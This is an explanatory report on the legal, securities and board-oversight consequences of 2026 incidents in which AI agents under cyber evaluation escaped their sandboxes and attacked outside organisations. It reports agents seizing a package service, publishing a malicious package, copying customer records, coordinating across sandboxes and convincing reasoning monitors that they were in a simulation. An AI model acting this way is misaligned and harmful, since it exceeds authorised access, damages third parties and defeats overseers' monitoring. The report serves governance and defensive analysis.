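OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The alert came after Hugging Face's announcement and concerned OpenAI's own systems, yet a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI caught the attack on Hugging Face. The statement may be literally true, but it made OpenAI's monitoring sound better than it was.

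Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's 37-page August report left out the prompt the company had given the agents. The report also contained no code, while Hugging Face's shorter account included specific lines. Both omissions make it harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI's instructions contributed to the attack.

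Anthropic found its own incidents, which should have earned it more credit, but some readers were suspicious. Constellation Research asked in *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* whether the July post was partly marketing. Anthropic had stressed that Claude did not try to escape and that its newest model stopped once it recognised a real target. Constellation Research also noted that Anthropic would not have known of the incidents without OpenAI's disclosure. In June, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) had already mentioned long-standing complaints that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing", advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

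The July post made the newest model look good, although Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three incidents. In September, Anthropic published replays in which that model rarely stopped, along with worse details of the damage. A company interested only in advertising would have had little reason to publish either. OpenAI's post was also partly promotional, ending with an invitation for defenders to apply for access to its models.

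Disclosure can also produce bad publicity more than once, so a developer that searches its records thoroughly may look worse than one that never searches. In October Anthropic reported that its agents had meddled with government websites during testing, according to Moon (2026) in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Later that month, NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* described the four earlier break-ins as previously undisclosed, although Anthropic had published all four by 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

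### Delayed models and the November statement

Higher standards can also mean lost sales. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The value of the lost sales is not public, but releasing the earlier model with a known fault would have given a future claimant strong evidence of carelessness.

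NDTV reports that Anthropic paused its riskier training environments after the break-ins. Anthropic also delayed training a new flagship model by more than a month, but it did that to protect its models from theft.

On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It drew more than 1,000 signatures within a week. According to The Next Web's account, the criticism is mainly about strategy. The signatories object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop commitments to pause unilaterally. The statement is evidence that Anthropic's reputation has suffered among people who follow AI closely, but not that the intrusions caused this.

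### Anthropic's warnings to investors

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The statement includes a prospectus, which describes the business and its "risk factors", meaning what could make the shares lose value. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June and published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October.

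Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Several concern agents:

- Agents could delete data, break into other systems or make payments "before effective intervention is possible" (NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*).
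- Anthropic's monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*).
- Customers could sue over an agent's actions even if they configured or supervised it themselves (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*).
- The whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).
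- A serious incident at any developer could damage the reputation of them all (Boston 25 News).

The third warning shows that Anthropic does not expect its commercial terms to protect it fully. Outside securities litigation, a hacked company could quote the first warning to show that Anthropic foresaw this kind of harm.

Anthropic also reports the four break-ins as actual events. IBTimes UK writes that the sessions involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and that Anthropic attributes the open connection to an evaluator's configuration error. An investor's lawyer would check whether the prospectus gives enough weight to Anthropic's September finding that its models were reckless, because Anthropic could easily replace an evaluator, but a reckless tendency in its models could cause more break-ins.

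Investors do not seem to have been deterred before the IPO. Bloomberg put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, and the Los Angeles Times reported estimates as high as $2 trillion in late October. These estimates are not market prices, and they reflect expected growth far more than safety. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats misbehaving agents as an investment risk that grows as they get more autonomy and access to real systems.

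### Whether a listed developer must announce a break-in

Item 1.05, which the SEC added to Form 8-K in 2023, requires a publicly traded company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days after deciding that the incident is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

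The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" the company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. An agent's attack on another organisation may well be conducted through the developer's systems. But the definition also requires danger to the developer's own systems or the information in them, so an attack that harms only outsiders probably falls outside it.

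If OpenAI had been a listed company in July, it might have had to report under Item 1.05, because its agents took control of its own package service and later broke into its own research infrastructure. The SEC has said that even an accident can count as an incident. Item 1.05 would fit the Irregular exercises less well, since the known damage was to other organisations.

The rule did not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic in July because neither had listed shares. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are listed, but a break-in would have to be very serious to matter to investors in companies of that size, though the SEC expects companies to consider lost trust and likely lawsuits as well as repair bills when they judge this. As with data-breach laws, the duty falls most clearly on the hacked company, if it is listed.

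### Risks that have already happened

Suppose a developer learns in March that its agent broke into the systems of a hospital's suppliers. In May, the developer tells investors that its agents "could" reach other organisations' systems. The warning is accurate, but a reader will assume that none has done so yet.

The Ninth Circuit has let shareholders sue over risk warnings that left out problems the company allegedly already knew about. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), Google had found a flaw that exposed private data on its social network, yet Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. In *In re Facebook* (2023), the company had warned that misuse of its users' data could harm its business when it allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused some of that data. The court let the claim continue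 even though nobody yet knew how much harm would follow. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling on the dispute.

When Anthropic submitted its draft in June, some of its agents' break-ins had already happened, but it had not yet discovered them. It knew of all four by October and reported them, which makes a claim based on them much weaker. The risk comes from incidents that a developer has not found or has described too mildly.

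Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a material falsehood or misleading omission in a registration statement, and the company is liable even if it was honest and careful. If Anthropic's registration statement said that only four break-ins had occurred, and a fifth from before the share sale came to light, the statement would be false. Anthropic could not escape liability by proving that it had searched carefully, though the investor would still have to show that the error was material. A statement that Anthropic knew of four break-ins would still be true.

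Suppose an investor buys 100 shares at $50 in the offering, and they fall to $40 when a break-in that the registration statement omitted becomes public. The investor could claim up to $1,000, less any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. Investors must also trace their shares to the faulty registration statement, which can be difficult for those who buy on the market later. Claims over statements outside the offering usually rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which requires proof of intent or serious recklessness.

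These rules can leave an investor better protected than the organisation whose systems the agent entered. Section 11 covers purely financial loss, which negligence law often does not, and unlike a CFAA claim, it doesn't require intent. However, investors brought none of the three lawsuits over the intrusions described earlier, and a successful claim would need a misleading statement as well as a loss.

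Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a special share, so investors who think the company runs its tests badly can sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders on those matters.

### Safety claims as evidence

Investors can also sue over statements that a company wrote for other readers. The software company SolarWinds published a description of its security practices for customers on its website. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's fraud case against the company but let the claims over that web page proceed, because investors could read it too. The SEC dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether the page was fraudulent.

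AI developers publish many such statements. California's deception claim already relies on what OpenAI told the public about its testing. In an announcement on 21 July, OpenAI said its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" and also explained how agents had got out of it. An investor would struggle to show that this announcement was misleading, but could have a stronger case based on a similar description published before the attack.

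Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". This is an opinion about probabilities, and one bad incident would not prove it false. In *Omnicare* (2015), however, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut its basis. The report includes a section on its limitations, which would help Anthropic's defence. A claimant would look for undisclosed internal test results that contradicted the opinion.

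Companies often defend optimistic predictions under a federal safe harbour for forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings, but it does not apply to initial public offerings. OpenAI has lawyers working on such an offering, according to Semafor, so it will probably have to explain to investors the more than 80 losses of control it reportedly admitted to California.

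## Directors' duty to oversee the risk

Shareholders who think a board ignored a danger can sue the directors personally, usually on the company's behalf. In suits on the company's behalf, called derivative suits, any money the directors pay goes to the company. If OpenAI's shareholders won one over the July attack, the money would compensate OpenAI for losses such as penalties, legal fees and delayed research, and Hugging Face would get none of it.

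A company can be liable for one engineer's carelessness, but directors are liable only for their own conduct. The California Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, names no director. Delaware law, which governs the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic, makes it very hard to sue directors over poor oversight.

### No reporting system, or ignored warnings

Delaware's Court of Chancery described the duty of oversight in *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had made illegal payments to doctors. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court confirmed that directors can breach the duty in two ways:

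- They make no real attempt to set up a system that brings the company's main risks to their attention.
- They have a system but consciously ignore it or its warnings.

Either way, the shareholder must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Aneiros and Woody (2023), in *Caremark's Butterfly Effect*, cite the *Caremark* court's remark that few claims are harder to win. Even gross negligence is not enough, and most large Delaware companies have a charter clause that protects directors from paying damages for carelessness.

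Suppose a board hears that an agent has escaped from a test, accepts management's plan to fix the network and asks too few questions. If another agent escapes, the company may have been negligent, but the directors probably did not act in bad faith. They would face a much greater risk of liability if they knew that agents were still breaking into other organisations' systems and agreed not to discuss it until after a product launch.

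### Risks central to the business

Courts expect more of a board when a risk is central to what the company does. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after three people died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. Managers dealt with food inspectors, but the board had no committee or regular process for food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because few risks are more important than food safety to a company that makes only ice cream.

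In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. That case settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety.

In January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing jet in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. Shareholders sued again, and this time they lost. In *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), the judge noted that the board had discussed safety at every meeting. The shareholders listed 95 pages of reports to the board as ignored "red flags", but most described general risks or problems that managers were already working on. A warning counts as a red flag only if it shows that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and if it resembles the harm that follows.

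A board that receives thorough reports is safer than one that receives none, even if some of the reports are alarming. In a case against the drug maker Teligent, the court held that a board falls short of the minimum if it lets managers decide whether and when to tell it about compliance problems, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*.

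The escape of agents from their test environments is probably a central risk for a company that trains models to hack. For a business that only uses agents, whether they pose a central risk depends on what they do. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that the oversight duty applies once a company manages its important risks through AI. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI by 14 May 2026.

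### Business risk and lawbreaking

Delaware judges rarely second-guess a board that takes a commercial risk, because boards have to decide how much to spend on safety. But directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, even if it would be profitable. In *Massey Energy* (2011), the court thought shareholders had a strong claim over allegations that a coal company had flouted mine-safety rules to cut costs.

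This distinction explains why shareholders have usually lost cases about cybersecurity. In 2020, hackers put malicious code into SolarWinds' software updates and used it to reach the company's customers. Shareholders sued the directors, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022 because the shareholders had not shown that SolarWinds broke any law, and because deciding how hard to guard against criminals is a business judgement.

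The judge could imagine directors being liable for ignoring a business risk in an extreme case, but knew of no Delaware decision that had held them liable on that basis. The Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* interprets the decision as leaving room for claims about a risk on which a company depends heavily, especially where voluntary industry standards call for action. This interpretation would help shareholders of an AI developer, but it stretches a decision that the directors won.

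A shareholder could also argue that OpenAI is more like Blue Bell than SolarWinds, because SolarWinds was the victim of an attack, while OpenAI's own agents carried one out. This is a good reply, but the shareholder still hasn't identified a law that the directors knowingly let OpenAI break. The CFAA is a poor candidate because an intrusion that no person intended probably doesn't violate it.

California's SB 53 is more promising because it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. But OpenAI's SB 53 framework mostly covers models the company deploys externally, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), a review by critics of OpenAI's restructuring. If so, the framework may have contained few commitments about internal tests for the board to knowingly ignore.

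### How far OpenAI's warnings travelled

OpenAI had several warnings before July, but a red-flag claim depends on who received them. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a summary of a New York Times report on one of these warnings. Two employees had emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

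The table combines that report with OpenAI's own account.

| Warning | Who is known to have received it | Did it reach the board? |
|---|---|---|
| Emails about monitoring, months before the attack | Top executives | Not public |
| Agents using a message board and the internet, around 26 May | An internal team | Not public |
| Scanning inside the research network, 27 June | On-call responders | Not public |
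| Takeover of the package service, found on 5 July | Incident responders | Not public |
| Link to the Hugging Face attack, 20 July | Executive leadership, through regular reports | Yes; OpenAI was briefing its board-level safety committee by 21 July |

OpenAI doesn't say whether the leaders responsible for incident response knew in early July that agents had seized administrator control of the package service, or who above them approved restarting the tests. Those two facts would matter more to a shareholder than most of the technical detail in the report.

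Shareholders would argue that OpenAI had no dependable way of getting this kind of warning to its directors. Agents controlled a central service for more than a week, yet nobody is known to have told the board. OpenAI's repair plan includes rules for when staff must escalate misbehaviour by models and who may stop a test. Shareholders would argue that a board overseeing such tests should already have had those rules in place.

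The directors can argue that they had a working oversight system and that some employees misjudged what they saw. OpenAI already had an incident response plan, an internal group of safety leaders and a board-level Safety and Security Committee. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. The repair of the package service in early July failed, but that does not amount to bad faith.

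On the public record, the directors have the better case. The shareholders' best answer is that Kolter was describing delays to releases, while the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. A committee that examined only models intended for release might never have asked how OpenAI contained its experiments. Blue Bell's directors likewise received plenty of information about the business, but not about food safety.

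The shareholders' two theories also conflict, because the directors can hardly have ignored warnings if nobody told them about the escapes, and if managers did tell them, a reporting system existed. In the Teligent case, the court let the claim about the missing system proceed but dismissed the claim about ignored warnings because the board did not seem to have understood their significance.

This matters less for events after 21 July, because OpenAI's directors now know that its agents can escape and attack third parties. A similar attack would look much worse for them. OpenAI's pause after the sandbox incident in September is the sort of response that protects a board, even if the earlier precautions were inadequate.

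### Executives and the missing records

In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers (senior executives) also have a duty of oversight, usually limited to their own part of the business. An officer who learns of a serious danger there must deal with it or report it upwards. The executives who received the employees' emails could therefore be easier to sue than the board. In addition, the charter clauses that protect directors from paying damages for carelessness do not protect officers when the claim belongs to the company.

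The emails still don't prove an oversight claim against those executives. They were about weak monitoring in general, not agents already breaking into other companies, and *Boeing* shows how strictly a court may distinguish between the two. But monitoring was one of the things that failed in July, so the emails relate much more closely to what went wrong than many of Boeing's warnings did.

The board also usually decides whether a shareholder can sue on the company's behalf, including when the claim is against the company's own executives. The shareholder can proceed without the board's approval if at least half the directors could not consider the matter impartially. Not For Private Gain points out that two recently appointed OpenAI directors run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. A judge would probably want more evidence than that before finding that they could not be impartial.

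Shareholders have to make this argument without the full evidence. In the Boeing case, the judge limited them to company records obtained under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, as Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* reports. Since a 2025 amendment, the records available under section 220 are usually formal material such as board minutes and presentations. OpenAI's shareholders might learn what the safety committee discussed on 6 July, but not what engineers wrote to each other that day.

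State investigators in Alabama have subpoenaed OpenAI for the name of every employee who ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The response could reveal a warning that was left out of board presentations.

OpenAI's treatment of its safety staff is also in dispute. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company dismissed employees involved in the Hugging Face investigation, and that three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their firings. This does not show that OpenAI punished anyone for raising concerns, but the directors have reason to find out, because they depend on employees to tell them what is going wrong.

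### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected by the company's conduct. Hugging Face is among those affected by OpenAI's conduct, but it can't enforce this balancing duty. Under Delaware law only shareholders can, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

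OpenAI made stricter promises in October 2025, when California and Delaware agreed not to oppose its restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires that, on safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation.

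In most companies, how to balance speed against safety is a business judgement. But at OpenAI Group, a director who knowingly approved a dangerous test to protect shareholders' profits would violate its certificate of incorporation, which could be evidence of bad faith. The reply about releasing models on time, which the New York Times attributed to executives, is a reason to ask whether any director did this. It doesn't prove a breach, because the rule applies to directors rather than executives, and OpenAI could say that releasing models promptly also serves its mission.

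The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI Group. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee oversees safety in developing and deploying models. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair is not on OpenAI Group's board but may attend all board meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

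On paper, then, the committee's job covered the July tests, but it is less clear whether the committee could do that job. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that its part-time members had any dedicated staff. OpenAI had also promised that, within a year, a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board, but in September, weeks before the deadline, it had not named one.

The attorneys general can enforce these promises, but a hacked company cannot. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, planned to check on OpenAI every quarter and told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to. California's November lawsuit is not a claim under the memorandum, so the state may still have a separate claim if it finds that OpenAI broke its promises.

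### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic relies more on who chooses its directors. Under the plan it published in 2023, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The plan let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' agreement.

Directors elected by the trust may find it easier to put safety ahead of revenue. But they have the same duty of oversight as any other Delaware director, and the trust does not review tests itself. Independence would not have helped Anthropic's board in April if nobody had told the board that the company's security programme left out evaluations.

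What Anthropic's board knew about outside evaluators before July is not public. The programme is good evidence against bad faith, since the company was trying to improve its security and overlooked something important. The directors would have less of an excuse if Anthropic let the same gap reopen.

### Shareholder suits since July

No shareholder is publicly known to have sued a board over the agents' intrusions or demanded company records about them. Investors usually ask for records privately, so some requests may have gone unreported. OpenAI and Anthropic also had no public shareholders when the intrusions happened. People who buy shares in a later offering generally can't bring a derivative suit over what the board did before they owned any.

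Shareholders have sued boards over other AI risks. *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) describes a November suit over the use of creative works, images and voiceprints to train models. *Ellison, Oracle Board Accused Of Hiding AI Buildout Risks* (Corso, 2026) reports that in December an investor accused Oracle's directors of hiding the risks of the company's data-centre expansion. Neither case concerns agents, but both show that investors' lawyers are watching how boards handle AI.

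Oversight claims against directors rarely succeed, but they can be worth a lot. In July 2025 an $8 billion oversight claim against Meta's directors over users' privacy went to trial, perhaps the first of its kind against a public company's directors to do so, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled on the second day.

### Directors in the United Kingdom

British directors can be liable for ordinary carelessness. The Companies Act 2006 requires them to use the care, skill and diligence of a reasonable person in their position, and more if they have special expertise. A company can buy them insurance, but it can't excuse them in advance from liability for negligence.

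After a trader's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, the High Court banned three of its former directors from running companies. It held that directors may delegate a task but must still supervise the person doing it. On facts like OpenAI's, a British court could ask whether a competent director would have insisted on hearing about the events of 5 July. It would not have to find that anyone acted in bad faith.

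British shareholders seldom sue directors on a company's behalf, partly because they need a court's permission to continue the claim. The stricter standard matters most to the directors of British evaluators and of American developers' UK subsidiaries. It doesn't apply to AISI, which is part of the government and has no shareholders.

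## How a board can frame and estimate the exposure

A board can decide what kind of risk AI agents pose, estimate roughly what they could cost, and set rules for who may take that risk, even though it can't read thousands of test transcripts. How it classifies the risk determines which committee looks at the problem, what managers measure and whose losses they count.

### Four ways to frame the risk

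| Framing | Question it leads a board to ask | What it brings out | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Could somebody damage our systems or steal our data? | Passwords, access, monitoring, incident response | Harm that the company's own agents do to others |
| Supplier risk | Can we rely on the companies whose AI or tests we buy? | Contracts, dependence on a few vendors, tools that staff adopted without permission | Checks that each company assumed the other had made |
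| Product risk | Is the model we sell safe to use? | Faults that follow a model to every customer | Models never meant for sale, and tests without the safeguards customers get |
| Hazardous activity | Whom could this injure, and should we do it at all? | Strangers, rare disasters, containment | The value of testing, and small everyday failures |

Cybersecurity is the easiest category to use, because most large companies already have a committee and a budget for it. Official guidance tends to start there too. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate issued with other national cyber agencies, lists lost productivity, disrupted services, privacy breaches and security incidents as the dangers. It advises organisations to assess how these could affect their own operations.

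The tests that went wrong at Irregular would probably have passed an assessment of that kind. The danger came from the agent being tested, but the tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, so an intruder would have found little to steal. Anthropic concedes that a test range full of fictional companies may look low-risk for this reason.

Brown (2026) argues in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident* that many boards rehearse for the wrong event because they expect AI incidents to look like cybersecurity incidents. Brown, a Microsoft security adviser who also sits on corporate boards, expects directors to face a different question after an AI incident: "Why was this system allowed to act this way?"

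Reviewing supplier risk would at least have drawn a board's attention to the relationship between Anthropic and Irregular, but the usual measures would have revealed little about it. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), suggests that boards track the number of outside AI tools in use, unapproved tools and total spending. A company could do well on all three even if nobody had checked whether an evaluator's network was closed.

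Product risk covers a model's tendency to carry on when it should stop, which improving the network doesn't fix. The same model can behave very differently in different settings. OpenAI built a test of how readily its models attack systems outside the scope of ExploitGym. In early experiments, giving a model the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's commercial coding tool, could cut that tendency to under 1% of its usual level. A board that saw only results for the commercial version would learn very little about what the model might do in a cyber evaluation.

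A board can treat running AI agents as a hazardous activity, like blasting rock, which gives priority to protecting outsiders. It can do so whether or not a court would impose strict liability. However, directors who think only about the worst case may stop tests that show what protection a model needs.

### Testing and ordinary use

Cyber evaluations are best framed as a hazardous activity. The company tells a capable model to attack, deliberately removes protections and depends on containment to protect people who never agreed to take part. The 2026 record includes failures of each kind of containment, at organisations that specialise in this work. Most of the practical controls still come from cybersecurity, but framing the tests as a cybersecurity matter gives directors too little reason to ask whether a particular test should run.

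The exposure from ordinary use is closer to a mixture of product and cybersecurity risk. Lowenstein Sandler points out that none of the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI first disclosed happened in normal commercial deployment. Released models also have protections that the tests lacked. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and that the automatic checks in its coding product would have blocked two of them.

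Even with those protections, an agent isn't safe to leave unsupervised with a company's passwords. In the Australian gym case, the agent removed another customer from the waiting list and could not undo it, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*. Most everyday losses will probably look like that one or like PocketOS's deleted database, where the agent had too much access and nobody had to approve an action that was hard to reverse. *On the 2026 Board Agenda* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) recommends introducing agents in stages, which lets a company learn how they fail before they can do much harm.

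Some everyday work also belongs in the hazardous category. A bank that uses an agent to look for security holes in its own network is running something very like a cyber evaluation, and the agent can reach the systems of the bank's suppliers and customers.

### From Anthropic's review to a yearly rate

Anthropic's first review is the best public starting point for an estimate because it gives both the number of incidents and the number of runs that Anthropic searched.

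- Affected runs: 6 ÷ 141,006, or about 4.3 per 100,000.
- Incidents: 3 ÷ 141,006, or about 2.1 per 100,000.

The incident rate is more useful for estimating losses because four of the six runs hit the same organisation, which would need one clean-up and probably bring one claim.

Suppose an evaluator plans 50,000 similar runs next year. At Anthropic's rate, it should expect 50,000 × 3 ÷ 141,006, or about 1.06 incidents. If incidents happened independently, the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−1.06), or about 65%.

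Three incidents are very few to base a rate on. Even if every run were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would range from about 0.2 incidents a year, or one every five years, to about 3.1 a year.

### Why the rate misleads

The runs were not independent. All of Anthropic's known incidents happened in exercises from one evaluator whose machines were online by mistake. Running 10,000 more tests on a sealed network adds no risk of this kind, but a single run on an open network may harm somebody. At OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes found one another, which turned many apparently small tests into one large event.

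Counting test environments therefore makes more sense. A company might build 40 a year and guess that one in 50 has an unnoticed route to the internet, and that agents in such an environment have an even chance of harming an outsider. The expected number of incidents is then 40 × 1/50 × 1/2, or 0.4 a year. A check that finds nine out of ten open routes would cut this to 0.04. These inputs are invented too, but the company can replace the one-in-50 guess with a measurement by checking every environment it already has.

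The result also depends heavily on what the company counts. Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which an automatic first pass selected 9.2 million for closer review, and found the same four incidents. That is one incident per 120 million transcripts, compared with one per 47,000 runs in the first review. Although nothing had become safer, the rate is more than 2,500 times lower because most of the added transcripts came from work that was much less likely to end in a break-in.

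Early counts also tend to be incomplete. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed only one or two agents were involved. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI had to supply a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August after the outside reviewers noted gaps. If a company's search finds only half of its incidents, its true rate is double the one it calculates.

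The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. A board shouldn't add all of these to the total, because many cases of misbehaviour never affect an outsider.

Changes since July make the old rate a poor guide to next year. Anthropic now runs a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person, which should lower the rate. Stronger models could raise it again. So could longer runs, since OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a task.

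### Three loss scenarios

The developers have not published what the incidents cost, so every figure in this table is an assumption. The figures are in millions of dollars and show the costs to the company that ran the test, before any insurance, assuming it ends up paying the victims' clean-up costs.

| Type of cost | Contained | Data breach | Spread through a software registry |
|---|---|---|---|
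| Investigation and lawyers | 0.2 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Victims' clean-up | 0.05 | 2 | 100 |
| Notices, regulators and penalties | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Paused tests and delayed work | 0.25 | 3 | 50 |
| Lost customers | 0 | 2.5 | 75 |
| **Total** | **0.5** | **10** | **250** |

In the **contained** case, an agent enters one outsider's system, a monitor notices, and the company stops the run before the agent copies anything. The largest cost is the company's own lost time. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models. A large developer could lose far more than $250,000 this way.

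In a data breach scenario, the agent copies customer records from one company, much as Claude Opus 4.7 did. That company has to investigate, replace its credentials and tell its customers.

**Spread through a registry.** The agent publishes a malicious package that 2,000 organisations install, and each spends $50,000 on cleanup. Claude Mythos 5's package reached only 15 systems, but a package that developers already used, or one that stayed up over a weekend, could have reached ordinary businesses.

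Suppose the company thinks that 50% of incidents will be contained, 48% will be data breaches and 2% will spread widely. The average loss per incident is then:

(0.50 × $0.5 million) + (0.48 × $10 million) + (0.02 × $250 million) = about $10 million

Half of that average comes from an event the company gave a one-in-50 chance. If the true chance were one in ten, with correspondingly fewer contained incidents, the average would be about $30 million. We can't tell from Anthropic's record which estimate is right, because even at one in ten, there would be a 66% chance of seeing no disaster in the first four incidents.

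A board should therefore be wary of relying on a single expected-loss figure. It can use that figure to decide how much to spend on prevention, but it should decide whether to allow a test at all by asking whether the company could pay for the worst plausible result.

### Which tests need approval, and what proof

The team running a test wants results and often has a deadline, so a board could require approval from outside the team for any test that combines an agent able to attack systems with weak protection for other organisations.

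| Test | Who approves it | Proof needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Production safeguards on, no route to the internet | The test team | A current check of the network |
| Safeguards off, no route to the internet | A security manager outside the team | A fresh check by somebody who did not build the environment |
| Safeguards off, with a shared service that is itself online | A senior executive not responsible for the release date | An attempted escape by the model under supervision, and a live network monitor |
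| Safeguards off, internet access on | The same executive, after telling the board's risk or safety committee | Limits on sites and uploads that the network enforces, and a person watching |
| Restart after an agent has got past a barrier | The same executive, with security's written agreement | An explanation of the cause, and a new escape attempt against the repaired system |

The third row covers arrangements like OpenAI's package service, which a board would not learn about from a statement that agents had no direct internet access. OpenAI now also forbids indirect routes for high-risk work and puts two separate layers of network controls around that work. The last row would have applied on 7 July. An escape attempt against the rebuilt service might not have found the second flaw, but agents taking the real test got online within about a day.

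The stricter approval in the next row down could also be justified if the model is more capable than any previously run in the environment, if the team does not know whether the tasks are solvable, or if the agents have unusually large computing budgets.

Proof that a sandbox is isolated should come from outside it, because an engineer can check the settings and still miss a route out. The network itself should record every attempt to leave. Bloch, in *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, recommends designing everything on the assumption that an agent will get around it. The check also goes out of date, so it should be repeated. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found several misconfigurations that its models had used, although none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

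The monitor should not rely only on what an agent writes about itself. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after a run and found they would have missed the PyPI attack, because they also accepted Claude's argument that it was in a simulation. AISI found its incident through ordinary security monitoring, which detected traffic to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.

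### Who can stop a run

Any trained person on call should be able to stop a run without asking the team that owns it. Restarting should be harder than stopping, because an unnecessary stop wastes some computing time and delays the work, while a run that wrongly continues can destroy another organisation's database.

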